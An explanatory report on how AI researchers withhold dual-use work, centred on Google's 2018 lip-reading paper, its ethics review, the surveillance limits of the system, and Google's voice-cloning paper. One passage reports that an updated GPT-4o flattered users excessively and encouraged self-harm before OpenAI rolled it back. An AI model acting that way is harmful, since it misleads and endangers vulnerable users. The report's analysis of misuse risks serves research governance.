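# Withholding AI research because it could be misused: Google's lip-reading paper and the practice of staged release

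## What can be held back from a research publication, and why

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. For example, software that reads speech from video of a speaker's lips could help people who are hard of hearing follow a conversation, but it could also help a spy eavesdrop from across the street. Biologists use the term for work such as experiments on dangerous microbes, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons as examples of harm. Many life scientists may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

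Developers build a machine-learning system by writing code that adjusts a model, step by step, until it performs well on training data. This process produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) therefore describes AI as dual-use on two levels: people can use a system directly for good or bad ends, and they can also modify a system that its makers designed only for good ones.

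An author who fears misuse has many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is partial publication, which means releasing some components of the work, such as the paper, and holding back others, such as the code, data or model.

### Why machine-learning researchers expect open papers and code

Most scientists treat open sharing as the default. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, kept to that default even for dangerous biology. Under its 2007 principles, set out in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, any restriction should be "the rare exception rather than the rule".

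Machine-learning researchers are firmly committed to openness. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite as signs of this the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and the move by many top conferences towards demanding code and datasets. In a companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), they write that researchers value openness because it spreads the benefits of research across society and speeds up science by letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work.

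Publishing code and data lets outsiders check an experiment by rerunning it, and reuse the parts in their own work. For example, the Pile, a collection of training text that the volunteer group EleutherAI made public, has been used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people who download a model can run it without sending data to its maker, and can rely on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. Public weights also help safety researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose weights let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best then available.

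Openness may also help defence, since people who build detectors for fake text or video need examples of the fakes. This argument came largely from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually publish it once the vendor has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the argument applies to AI as well as its supporters assume.

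AI research has always been less open in practice than its norms suggest. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or laboratories always publish fully runnable systems, and that many leave out details needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a laboratory kept its code private for fear of misuse or because it never prepared the code for release. Biologists and security researchers have established procedures for risky publications. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* observes that AI researchers have had less time to develop them.

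### The parts of an AI result

An AI researcher can separately publish an insight, a detailed method, a dataset, code or a trained model. Each saves people who want to copy the research a different kind of work.

| Component | What it saves someone who wants to copy the result | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement that something works | Doubt about whether the attempt is worth making | No |
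| The idea | The original insight | No |
| The method in detail | Trial and error over design and training settings | No |
| Training data | Finding, collecting and labelling examples | No, once others have copies |
| Code | Programming | No, once others have copies |
| Weights | The whole cost of training | No, once others have copies |
| Use through a service | All of the above, but only while access lasts and without a copy of the model | Yes, apart from outputs that users have kept |

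An announcement can help a criminal even if it doesn't describe the technique. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard and give the example of voice cloning, the use of software to imitate a particular person's voice. A fraudster who had never considered voice cloning learns that it exists, and a convincing demonstration by a respected laboratory may help the fraudster persuade a superior to pay for it.

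How much the other parts matter depends on who wants them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it alone. A strong insight helps expert groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from a good paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the computing power for training. So a laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds its code hinders amateurs but does little to stop a well-staffed intelligence service. Each component can also carry a different marginal risk, which is the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

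There is some evidence that withholding code slows people down, though only until someone else can supply what is missing. Face2Face, which presented a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, was published without its code, and Ovadya and Whittlestone reported three years later that nobody had turned the technique into an easily usable product. That is a single case, and nobody knows what would have happened if the code had been public. Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT was released without the last piece of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive replies. As Shevlane notes, users could find substitutes for that code online.

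Omissions also hinder honest users. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts what a developer can release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, components for analysing its risks, and components for replicating it. The clearest example of overlap is training data, which a copier needs to rebuild the model and an auditor needs to look for biases.

Holding back a model's weights lets a developer withdraw the model later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b because it had published the weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Even a model run as a service reveals a little of what it can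 do, because users can train a new model on the answers they collect. Limiting the number of queries slows this down.

### Four ways of withholding

Authors can leave out components, delay publication, restrict who receives the material, or change how they describe the work. They can also combine these.

Researchers can try to limit misuse without withholding a whole component. NSABB suggests that biologists try to "decouple" the dangerous material from the useful science, for instance by cutting technical details about an enabling technology. Some machine-learning researchers have published code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use.

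A delay can run to a fixed date or until some event, such as another group's replication of the work. The authors can also reassess the risk at intervals, such as every two months. In a staged release, they release a system in steps, by size, level of detail or group of users, leaving time between steps to observe the effects. The usual purpose is to give defenders time to prepare. NSABB sensibly asks for a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", since a delay without one is hard to tell from a refusal to publish.

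One way to restrict who receives the material is managed access, in which researchers give it only to people whom they have checked and who have accepted conditions. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers in 2019 were using error-prone web searches to vet strangers who asked for their models. Recipients can also pass files on, and Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable for anything downloadable, though still worth having as a barrier.

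The last of the four can involve telling the public more as well as less. Authors may avoid spelling out criminal uses, or avoid the press altogether. NSABB instead recommends explaining why the findings matter, what safety measures were in place, and how carefully the authors weighed the danger. These aims can conflict. Silence about voice cloning keeps the idea from some fraudsters, but public alarm may push telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number.

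### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, who drew on systems announced between 2018 and 2022, sorts the ways to release a whole AI system into six levels, from closed to open. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen began at this level, though Google did announce it. The second level is staged release. The third is hosted access, which lets people type requests into the developer's website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model, so outsiders can build products on it and test it more thoroughly. At the fifth level, people can download the system with its weights but without some other components, often the training data. At the most open level, everything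 is public, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built.

Staged release is hard to place in this series because it moves through the other levels rather than being a fixed degree of openness. A leak can also cut it short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

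People often use "open source" for both of the last two levels, which obscures what has been released. The benefits and risks depend on which combination of components is public, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, and an open-source model as one that also comes with other essential components, such as code and training data, and with the freedom to use, study, change and share it.

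Solaiman found that, up to 2022, the more powerful language models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Open-weight developers have since kept fairly close behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Whether open or closed weights are safer may depend on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the concern that opening the weights of some models could lead to acute misuse, while keeping the weights of others closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

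A position on this scale indicates what people may obtain, but gives much less information about what they can do with it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate the release of a component from access to it, and divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and the quality of its documentation). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but they estimated that running it at home required at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000, not including servers. Renting computers was cheaper to start with, and smaller models could run on a personal computer.

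Usability can matter as much as cost. Ovadya and Whittlestone recall that software could generate realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone produce one instantly, which was obviously useful to people who create fake accounts. So a researcher who releases weights without a convenient interface has held something back, but only until somebody else builds one.

### Structured access

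Structured access means letting people use a model through a service that its developer controls, without giving them the model. Shevlane starts from a problem with all selective publication of technical knowledge, which is that no amount of information allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Users with too little information cannot run the system, and users with enough to run it can do as they like. Structured access offers a way around this because people can use a model without having a copy of it.

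A developer that lets people use a model without releasing it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a filter on the model's answers, or part of the procedures around it. When OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an API, it generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, forbade spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It could watch for breaches and cut off offenders. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits or building their own version without them. The developer does this by keeping the weights on its own servers and capping the number of queries.

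When a developer offers a model only through an API, outsiders lose some of the benefits of open weights, though perhaps not all. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send an analysis tool to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Users would still have to accept monitoring, which is awkward for anyone with confidential data. Solaiman and colleagues add that the provider can change the model without notice.

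A more serious objection is that structured access lets developers, who often have something to sell, decide who may do what with a technology. Shevlane replies that distributing a technology widely does not by itself distribute power. Each person who downloads a model is free to use it but has no say over how others use it, and those who already have authority may benefit most. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This is a fair answer to the claim that making a model downloadable makes it democratic, but it does less to justify leaving the decision with the company. Shevlane therefore proposes that governments or independent bodies set the terms of access, though he could not yet point to a working example.

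## Google's lip-reading paper, 2018

In July 2018, researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind, two AI labs owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, published a paper on a system that transcribes speech from silent video of a person's mouth. They called it V2P, for "Vision to Phoneme" (a phoneme is a single speech sound, such as the "f" in "fair"). On short YouTube clips, it made fewer than half as many errors as professional lip readers. That December, Google cited the work as an example of research it had modified after an internal ethics review. Google never released the system's code, training data or weights.

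The researchers wanted to help people who can move their lips but cannot produce sound. Many of these people have had a tracheostomy, an operation that opens an airway in the neck, bypassing the voice box. Surgeons in the United States performed 103,925 tracheostomies in 2014, and patients stayed in hospital for 29 days on average. Some wake from an emergency operation unable to speak, and a spinal injury may also prevent them from writing. A lip-reading program might let them talk to nurses, and people who have permanently lost their voices might use one for phone calls. The researchers offered these uses as hypotheses, and they tested V2P on YouTube speakers rather than on patients.

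An eavesdropper could use the same program. A microphone usually has to be close to the people talking, but a camera can film them from much further away.

### How V2P turns lip movements into words

V2P consists of a pipeline that prepares the video, a neural network that estimates which sounds the lips are making, and a decoder that turns those sounds into words.

The researchers started with about 140,000 hours of audio segments from YouTube, with transcripts. Much of it was no use for lip reading because the speaker was off screen, far from the camera or facing away. Their pipeline found the faces in each video and discarded clips that failed a series of checks. For example, the speaker's eyes had to be at least 80 pixels apart and the head within 30 degrees of facing the camera. A small separate network compared the lip movements with the soundtrack to catch clips where the voice belonged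 to someone else, such as a narrator. After this filtering, 3,886 hours remained, which was less than 3% of the original but still the largest lip-reading dataset anyone had built.

The pipeline then cropped each frame to a 128-pixel-wide square around the mouth and converted the transcript into phonemes. The network's first five layers detect patterns such as lips closing in small patches of the cropped image, over a few frames at a time. Three further layers combine this information across the whole clip, both forwards and backwards, because the shape of the mouth at one moment depends on the sounds before and after it. For each time step, the network outputs a probability for each of 41 speech symbols and for a "blank", which means that no new sound begins there.

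A transcript shows which sounds the speaker made but not exactly when. The researchers dealt with this by using a standard method called connectionist temporal classification, which considers every possible timing. To read a sequence of symbols, one merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With "_" for the blank and letters standing in for sounds, both "b e e _ e" and "b e _ e e" become "bee". The probability of the correct sequence is the sum over all the timings that reduce to it:

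P(correct sequence | video) = sum over timings of [P(symbol at step 1 | video) × … × P(symbol at last step | video)]

Training adjusts the weights to make this total as large as possible.

The researchers predicted sounds rather than letters because multiplying the probabilities treats the choice at each step as independent of the others. "Fare" and "fair", for example, sound the same and look the same on the lips. If a network sees each spelling equally often, it learns that the third letter is equally likely to be "r" or "i", and the fourth "e" or "r". Choosing the two letters independently would then produce "faie" and "farr" as often as the real words. A network that predicts sounds has one correct output for both words, and the decoder can choose the spelling.

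The decoder looks up the sounds in a pronouncing dictionary and weighs the possible sentences by how common their word sequences are in ordinary text. It uses about 50 million word sequences, each up to five words long, and a vocabulary of about a million words. The word sequences help because many sounds are hard to tell apart by sight. V2P sometimes confused "p" with "b", and it often missed "d", "n" and "t", which the speaker forms behind the teeth.

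Because the decoder is separate, a user can change the vocabulary without retraining the network. The researchers presented this as an advantage for specialised uses. A hospital could favour the phrases patients need most, but an eavesdropper could as easily add the names of people or places of interest.

### The comparison with professional lip readers

The researchers measured accuracy by word error rate. To calculate it, one counts the smallest number of word changes that would turn the system's transcript into the correct one, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript:

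word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

For example, suppose a speaker says "meet me at the station at noon" and the system produces "meet me at station at new moon". The system left out "the", replaced "noon" with "new" and added "moon". That is three errors for seven spoken words, or 43%, which is close to V2P's average. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words.

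The main test set contained about 37 minutes of video and 7,100 words. The researchers retrained versions of two earlier lip-reading systems, LipNet and Watch, Attend and Spell, on their own data, so that a larger dataset alone would not explain V2P's lead.

| Who or what produced the transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Professional lip readers, without context | 92.9% |
| Version of LipNet | 89.8% |
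| Professional lip readers, with context | 86.4% |
| Version of Watch, Attend and Spell | 76.8% |
| V2P with a simplified decoder that knows only how common single words are | 53.6% |
| V2P | 40.9% |
| Comparable system listening to the sound | 18.3% |

The lip readers worked for a professional company and transcribed a subset of the test clips. They could watch each clip up to ten times, at normal or half speed, and they saw the speaker's whole head, whereas V2P's input showed only the mouth. In the version without context, they transcribed 274 clips of at least six words. In the other version, the researchers gave them the video's title, its category and the first six words as context, and they transcribed 153 clips of at least twelve words.

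These conditions were generous in some ways but unlike a lip reader's normal work. Professionals rely heavily on knowing who is speaking and what the conversation is about, and the six words and a title they were given are a poor substitute. V2P also had the advantage of training on clips selected by the same pipeline as the test clips, and the researchers removed blurry clips from the test. The result is good evidence that V2P was better than professionals at transcribing short, clear clips of strangers, but it doesn't establish that V2P would beat a professional who could watch a whole meeting.

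V2P did worse on video from elsewhere. On LRS3, a public test made from TED and TEDx talks, its error rate was 55.1%.

A transcript with an error rate of 40% or 50% is an unreliable record of what somebody said, but it may still be good enough to reveal the subject of a conversation, or to pick out a few minutes from hundreds of hours of footage for a human to study. So how much the errors protect people depends on what the eavesdropper wants.

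### Google's AI Principles and the review

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, a month before the paper appeared. Employees had been protesting against its work analysing drone video for the US Defense Department. Google set out seven objectives, such as social benefit and safety, and four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy. One of the four was technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

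Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google had not specified the norms in this clause, at a time when the United States was rewriting many of them. The clause also permits surveillance that breaks no such norm. It covers what Google itself designs or deploys, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a paper that helps others build a surveillance tool.

The seventh objective is more useful for judging a paper. Under it, Google promised to work to limit harmful uses of its technology and to consider four factors:

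- the primary purpose and likely use of the technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use;
- whether the technology is unique or already generally available;
- whether its use will have a significant impact;
- whether Google is providing a general tool, integrating tools for customers or building something to order.

In December 2018 Google described how it was applying the principles. A "responsible innovation" team ran daily operations and made initial assessments. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical questions. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. Together they had carried out more than 100 reviews, considering the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and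 worst outcomes.

Google said that most projects had been consistent with the principles. It said it had modified some work, for example "research in visual speech recognition", or lip reading, to set out clearly both the benefits for people who need assistance and the "model limitations that minimize the potential for misuse".

Google did not identify the passages that had changed or say which of the three groups had asked for the changes. It also did not say whether the reviewers had seen the paper before July or only before the researchers posted a revised version in October.

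Public criticism came in October 2018, when the journalist Cade Metz opened *Efforts to acknowledge the risks of new AI technology* with the example of the lip-reading paper. The researchers had described how the system could help people with speech impairments, but had not discussed its value for surveillance. Google's December statement in effect replied to this criticism, though it did not mention the article. Since medical use was already the stated purpose in July, the review's main contribution may have been the account of the system's limits.

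Google took a firmer line on facial recognition than on lip reading, where it had only changed how it described the technology. In the same statement, it said it would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition API until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". One possible reason is that readers of a paper still have a lot of work to do before they can use the technology, while an API would have given customers a finished capability that Google ran and sold.

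### What Google published and what it kept

The paper was detailed, listing every layer of the network with its dimensions. The researchers gave the learning rate, the number of clips in each training batch and the way they lengthened the clips from 2 to 12 seconds during training. They also described the filters in the pipeline and the layers of the small network that matched lips to sound, and reported experiments that showed which design choices mattered.

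| Component | Published? |
|---|---|
| The idea and the results | Yes |
| Design of the network and training settings | Yes |
| Method for collecting and filtering the video | Yes |
| The 3,886 hours of training video | No |
| Code | No |
| Weights | No |

In practice this was partial publication. Even experts who rebuilt the network from the paper would have needed a comparable dataset, and few organisations could search YouTube on Google's scale.

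It is less clear that Google withheld these components because of possible misuse. In its December statement, Google mentioned only the description of the research, not the code, data or weights. It had ordinary reasons for keeping all of them. The clips showed identifiable people and came from videos that belonged to others, and the code may have depended on Google's internal systems. Lip reading was also potentially valuable to Google, which sells speech recognition.

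Google was more explicit in other cases. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), it said it would not release code or models from a text-to-speech project because of the risk of harm. There is no similar statement about V2P. The public record therefore supports the claim that Google published only part of the work and changed how it was presented, but not the stronger claim that Google withheld the rest because of the review.

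### The 2019 white paper

Google explained more of its reasoning in early 2019 in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a document on how governments and companies should regulate AI. Google said it had "adjusted publication" of some of its most advanced work. In some cases it had constrained the models it developed and shared, and in others it had restricted the kind of research it pursued. Google did not name the projects, so it is unclear from the document what happened to V2P.

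Google said it preferred openness. It had released the Android phone operating system and the TensorFlow machine-learning software because it judged that the benefits largely outweighed misuse by a small fraction of users. It had not released a general facial recognition API, partly because customers might use it for extreme surveillance.

The white paper lists the main questions that Google asks before it shares research. They expand on the factors from 2018:

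- **Benefit and harm.** What is the likely use, and how beneficial is it? How easily could someone adapt the technology to do harm, and are there people with the skill and motivation to do so?
- **Uniqueness.** Is this a significant breakthrough, or are many others close to achieving it? Will it help bad actors more than it helps those who defend against them?
- **Mitigation.** Are there ways to detect misuse and protect against it? Would guidance on responsible use help, or would it alert bad actors?

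Google has not published its answers for lip reading, and the available facts give reasons both to publish and to withhold. The medical benefit could be large for the patients concerned, but the system would need little adaptation for eavesdropping, and intelligence services have both the skill and the motivation to do it. V2P was a big advance on earlier systems, but university researchers were working on the same problem, so suppressing the paper might have gained only a short delay.

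Mitigation is the most awkward question because lip reading leaves no trace that the speaker could check, whereas a faked recording may contain traces that a detector can find. People can cover their mouths or turn away, but only if they suspect that someone is filming. Google wrote that, where protection is lacking, it might have to hold work back until someone finds a fix. If its reviewers applied that standard to lip reading in 2018, they must have relied heavily on the system's limits to make misuse unlikely.

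The white paper does not weight these questions or set a threshold for withholding. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar criticism of the whole document. Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI* quotes her as calling it a good initial list that leaves a gap over "how to govern those things".

### Would the limits have prevented surveillance?

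Google argued that the system's limitations reduced the potential for misuse. One way to test this is to estimate how close a camera would have to be to record video like V2P's training clips. The researchers discarded clips in which the speaker's eyes were less than 80 pixels apart. The following estimate is this report's own, not Google's.

An adult's eyes are about 63 millimetres apart. If 80 pixels cover that distance, each pixel covers about 0.79 millimetres, and an image 3,840 pixels wide (the width of ordinary 4K video) covers about 3.02 metres at the speaker's position. A lens with a horizontal angle of view θ covers a width of 2 × d × tan(θ/2) at distance d. The greatest distance that meets the 80-pixel requirement is therefore:

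d = 3.02 m / (2 × tan(θ/2))

| Horizontal angle of view | Image 1,920 pixels wide | Image 3,840 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees, a wide view of a room | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| 10 degrees, a telephoto lens | 8.6 m | 17 m |
| 2 degrees, a very long telephoto lens | 43 m | 87 m |

This gives Google's argument some support in the case of ordinary security cameras. A wide-angle camera in the corner of a shop would rarely record a face at this size, and it might point down at people at an angle of more than 30 degrees. V2P would probably have worked badly if run on large quantities of existing security footage.

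The argument is much weaker when an eavesdropper has chosen a target. A 10-degree lens is roughly equivalent to a 200-millimetre lens on a full-frame camera, a lens many amateur photographers own. With 4K video, it could meet the requirement from across a street. Camera shake, poor light and people turning their heads would reduce the useful range, but a determined eavesdropper can try again.

The 80-pixel figure was also a filter on the training data, not a measured limit of the system. The researchers did not report how the error rate changed as faces became smaller, so it is unclear how well V2P would have worked at 60 pixels. They did measure the effect of head position, and found similar performance at all angles up to 30 degrees, the range used in training.

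Someone who wanted to go beyond these limits could have trained a new system on different clips. Low-resolution examples are easy to make by shrinking sharp video, and other researchers had already published work in 2017 on reading lips in profile. So the limits applied to one version of the system and would have lasted only until someone had a reason to remove them. A clear account of them helps the public judge the danger realistically, but it also helps a skilled attacker decide where to start.

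### Lip reading since 2018

Google kept its dataset private, but other researchers soon made up for some of what it had withheld. In 2018 a group at Oxford University publicly released two large datasets. One came from British television, and the other, which became the LRS3 test, contains hundreds of hours of TED and TEDx talks. A scholarship from Google DeepMind paid for part of that work, and Andrew Zisserman, one of the Oxford researchers, had also advised the V2P team.

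The error rate on LRS3 has fallen a long way since then.

| System | Year | Error rate on LRS3, from video alone | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2P (Google) | 2018 | 55.1% | No |
| AV-HuBERT (Meta) | 2022 | 26.9% | Yes |
| Auto-AVSR (Imperial College London and Meta) | 2023 | 19.1% | Yes |
| A later Google system | 2023 | 12.8% | No |

AV-HuBERT reduced the need for transcripts by first learning from video that had none. The Auto-AVSR team used existing speech recognition software to transcribe public videos, then trained a lip reader on the videos and transcripts. The team used 3,448 hours of video, slightly less than Google had used for V2P, and its lip reader's error rate was about a third of V2P's. V2P's private dataset therefore held other researchers back only until they had a cheap way to label video.

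Since 2022, anyone has been able to download a lip reader much better than V2P. Google's decision to withhold V2P's code and weights delayed misuse by three and a half years at most, if at all. Releasing the weights today would add almost no risk.

An error rate of 12.8% on LRS3 does not mean that software can follow a private conversation equally well. The TED speakers in LRS3 stand in good light, speak clearly and usually face an audience, and professionals film them with good cameras. Two people talking quietly in a café would be much harder to transcribe.

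The best-documented uses of automated lip reading are helpful ones. The Belfast company Liopa developed SRAVI, a phone app that recognises a limited list of phrases mouthed by hospital patients who cannot speak. The V2P researchers had a similar use in mind, though recognising a short list of phrases is far easier than recognising open conversation. Engineers also combine lip movements with sound to improve speech recognition in noisy places or to separate one person's voice from others. Public products are a poor guide to how much spies use lip reading, because an intelligence service that used it successfully would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

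### How Google's rules changed

Google's review system grew after 2018 and had three tiers by the time of the company's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, safety and user experience. Above them were the central responsible innovation team and separate committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives from research, product and business teams.

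According to Google, this executive council confirmed the facial recognition decision in 2018. The council advised the cloud computing team to work on narrower products instead. After several years of consultation, Google released a tightly restricted service that recognises celebrities. The 2018 decision therefore worked as a delay followed by a limited release, although the general-purpose service remained unavailable. In 2021 the council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously", but required a full review before any launch.

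Google also revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, after what it described as the departure of a prominent researcher. According to an undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also regularly looked at new papers and product ideas. They weighed the scale of the possible benefits and harms, consulted specialists and compared each case with earlier decisions. They could reject a project or recommend changes to it. Relying on earlier decisions should make reviews more consistent over time, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the decisions, and Google has published very few.

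On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. The list had included weapons and surveillance, and was still on the company's website the previous Thursday, according to AllSides' *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new principles still referred to international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out particular uses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected that Google had replaced specific promises with "imprecise commitments", and called on the company to honour its earlier promises.

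The change had little direct effect on lip reading, since the surveillance clause had never clearly applied to research papers. But it removed the only written rule that a reviewer could have cited specifically against a surveillance project. Reviewers now have to base such objections on a project's overall benefits and risks.

Google still reviews its AI systems, and Google (2025) describes governance that covers their whole development. The company draws on its own research and outside experts to list risks, including misuse, and uses the list to decide how to test systems before launch and what safeguards to add. *Our views on AI Policy* lists a further progress report, published in February 2026. Commercial reasons for withholding papers have meanwhile become more prominent. According to a report carried by Slashdot, former DeepMind researchers said in 2025 that the laboratory was most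 reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals.

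## Voice cloning: Google's text-to-speech paper and what other companies did

Google explained its decision about a voice-cloning paper much more fully than its decision about lip reading. In September 2018, researchers at DeepMind and Google described a system that could read out any text in a particular person's voice after training on very little audio of them. The following year, Google explained why it was willing to publish the paper but not the code or the models. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI later built better systems and at first kept them from the public too. By then, several of the circumstances behind Google's decision had changed.

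### How the system copies a voice

Chen, Assael and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech*, started from WaveNet, a neural network that produces sound one slice at a time, with 16,000 slices for each second of audio. WaveNet sounded natural but needed hours of recordings of each speaker, and the researchers wanted to reduce this to minutes or seconds. They thought this could help restore the voices of patients with conditions that damage speech, since few of these patients have long, clean recordings of themselves.

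Their network divides what it learns into two parts. A large set of shared weights captures how people in general turn text into speech, and a list of 200 numbers captures what is particular to one speaker. To produce a sentence, the network predicts each slice of sound from the slices before it, the text, the pitch and the speaker's 200 numbers:

P(recording) = P(slice 1 | text, pitch, speaker) × P(slice 2 | slice 1, text, pitch, speaker) × …

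The researchers first trained the network on about 800 hours of speech. Some 500 hours were audiobooks read by 2,302 people, and the rest came from ten speakers in a private collection. This was the slow part. They then tried three ways of fitting the trained network to a new voice:

- **Fit only the 200 numbers.** The shared weights stay fixed. There is so little to learn that a few seconds of audio are enough.
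- **Fit the numbers, then adjust everything.** The network could easily memorise a short sample, so the researchers set aside a tenth of it and used that part to decide when to stop.
- **Guess the numbers.** A second network estimates them directly from a recording, with no fitting at all.

The second method gave the best copies. It took 5,000 to 10,000 small adjustments to fit the 200 numbers and another 100 to 200 to fit the whole network. The third method was the quickest, but listeners found its copies only slightly or moderately similar to the real speaker.

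### How well people and machines could tell the difference

The researchers tested the system on 39 audiobook readers and on 21 American speakers from VCTK, a public collection of recordings that they had not used in training. Listeners scored clips from 1 to 5, first for how natural they sounded and then for how closely the voice matched a real clip of the same person. The table shows the results for the best method.

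| Measure | Real recordings | Copy made from 10 seconds | Copy made from up to 5 minutes (audiobooks) or 10 minutes (VCTK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, audiobooks | 4.38 | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Naturalness, VCTK | 4.45 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Similarity, audiobooks | 4.30 | 3.41 | 3.75 |
| Similarity, VCTK | 4.59 | 3.51 | 3.97 |
| Verification error, audiobooks | 2.47% | 3.17% | 1.85% |
| Verification error, VCTK | 2.79% | 7.34% | 4.33% |

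On the similarity scale, 3 means "moderately similar" and 4 means "very similar". The copies scored clearly below real recordings, and the researchers concluded that people could still tell the difference. That conclusion is reasonable, but the listeners were rating similarity and were not asked whether a voice was fake. They also had a real clip for comparison, while someone answering the phone has only a memory of the caller's voice.

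The last two rows come from speaker-verification software, which checks whether two recordings are of the same person. The software accepts a voice if the similarity score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the right person more often. The table gives the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. With a few minutes of audio, the software matched copies of the audiobook readers' voices to the right person more reliably than it matched real recordings. The researchers suggested that the copies may be closer to a speaker's average voice than the speaker's own varied speech is.

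They also tested whether the software gave real clips higher scores than copies of the same speaker. On VCTK, a randomly chosen real clip outscored a randomly chosen copy 56% of the time, where 50% would be no better than tossing a coin. The software was designed to compare speakers, so a detector built for synthetic speech might have done better. But a bank that relied on voice verification alone would have had little protection.

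### Google's reasons for publishing the paper without the code

Google used the paper as one of three worked examples in its 2019 progress report. The reviewers considered whether publication might cause overall harm and whether it might be unfair to some groups, for instance if voices of a certain age, accent or gender were easier to copy. Google did not report what they concluded about fairness.

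Google said voice cloning could help people with voice disabilities, people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles) and people recovering from a tracheotomy. It also said the technology could be used to impersonate particular people and to fool security systems that recognise a voice.

The reviewers judged that the potential for misuse was limited, for two main reasons. The system needed high-quality recordings, both for general training and for copying a particular person's voice, and "arbitrary recordings from the internet" were not good enough. Listeners could also tell the copies from the real voices. Google therefore concluded that the paper was in line with its AI Principles. It planned to keep publishing text-to-speech research and to put protected models on personal phones. It would not release code for building such models from arbitrary recordings, or the models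 themselves, "due to the risk of overall harm".

Google called the potential for misuse limited but withheld the code because of the harm it might do. These conclusions are consistent if releasing the code would have added more risk than publishing the paper. A reader of the paper still had to collect hundreds of hours of speech and train a network, while someone with the trained model could have gone straight to the fitting step with a few minutes of audio. Google did not make this argument, but it is the most natural way to reconcile the two conclusions.

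The reasoning has two weak points even by the standards of 2018. First, Google presented the need for clean recordings as a barrier, but Chen and colleagues had not tested the system without them. They left noisy recordings outside the scope of their paper and called the problem open. Second, the point about listeners does not address the security risk that Google had named, because a voice lock depends on software, and the paper's results showed software failing. Google's *Responsible AI*, a shorter account of the same review, leaves out voice-activated security.

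In 2020 Google used the case to set a rule for the whole company. Because text-to-speech could be useful in many products, a group of senior technical and business leaders reviewed the technology as a whole. They weighed easier-to-use products and better accessibility against the risks of impersonation, manipulated media and defamation. They recommended allowing text-to-speech in Google's products, but only with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device. They did not approve open-sourcing the models, because someone might use them for harmful deepfakes and misinformation.

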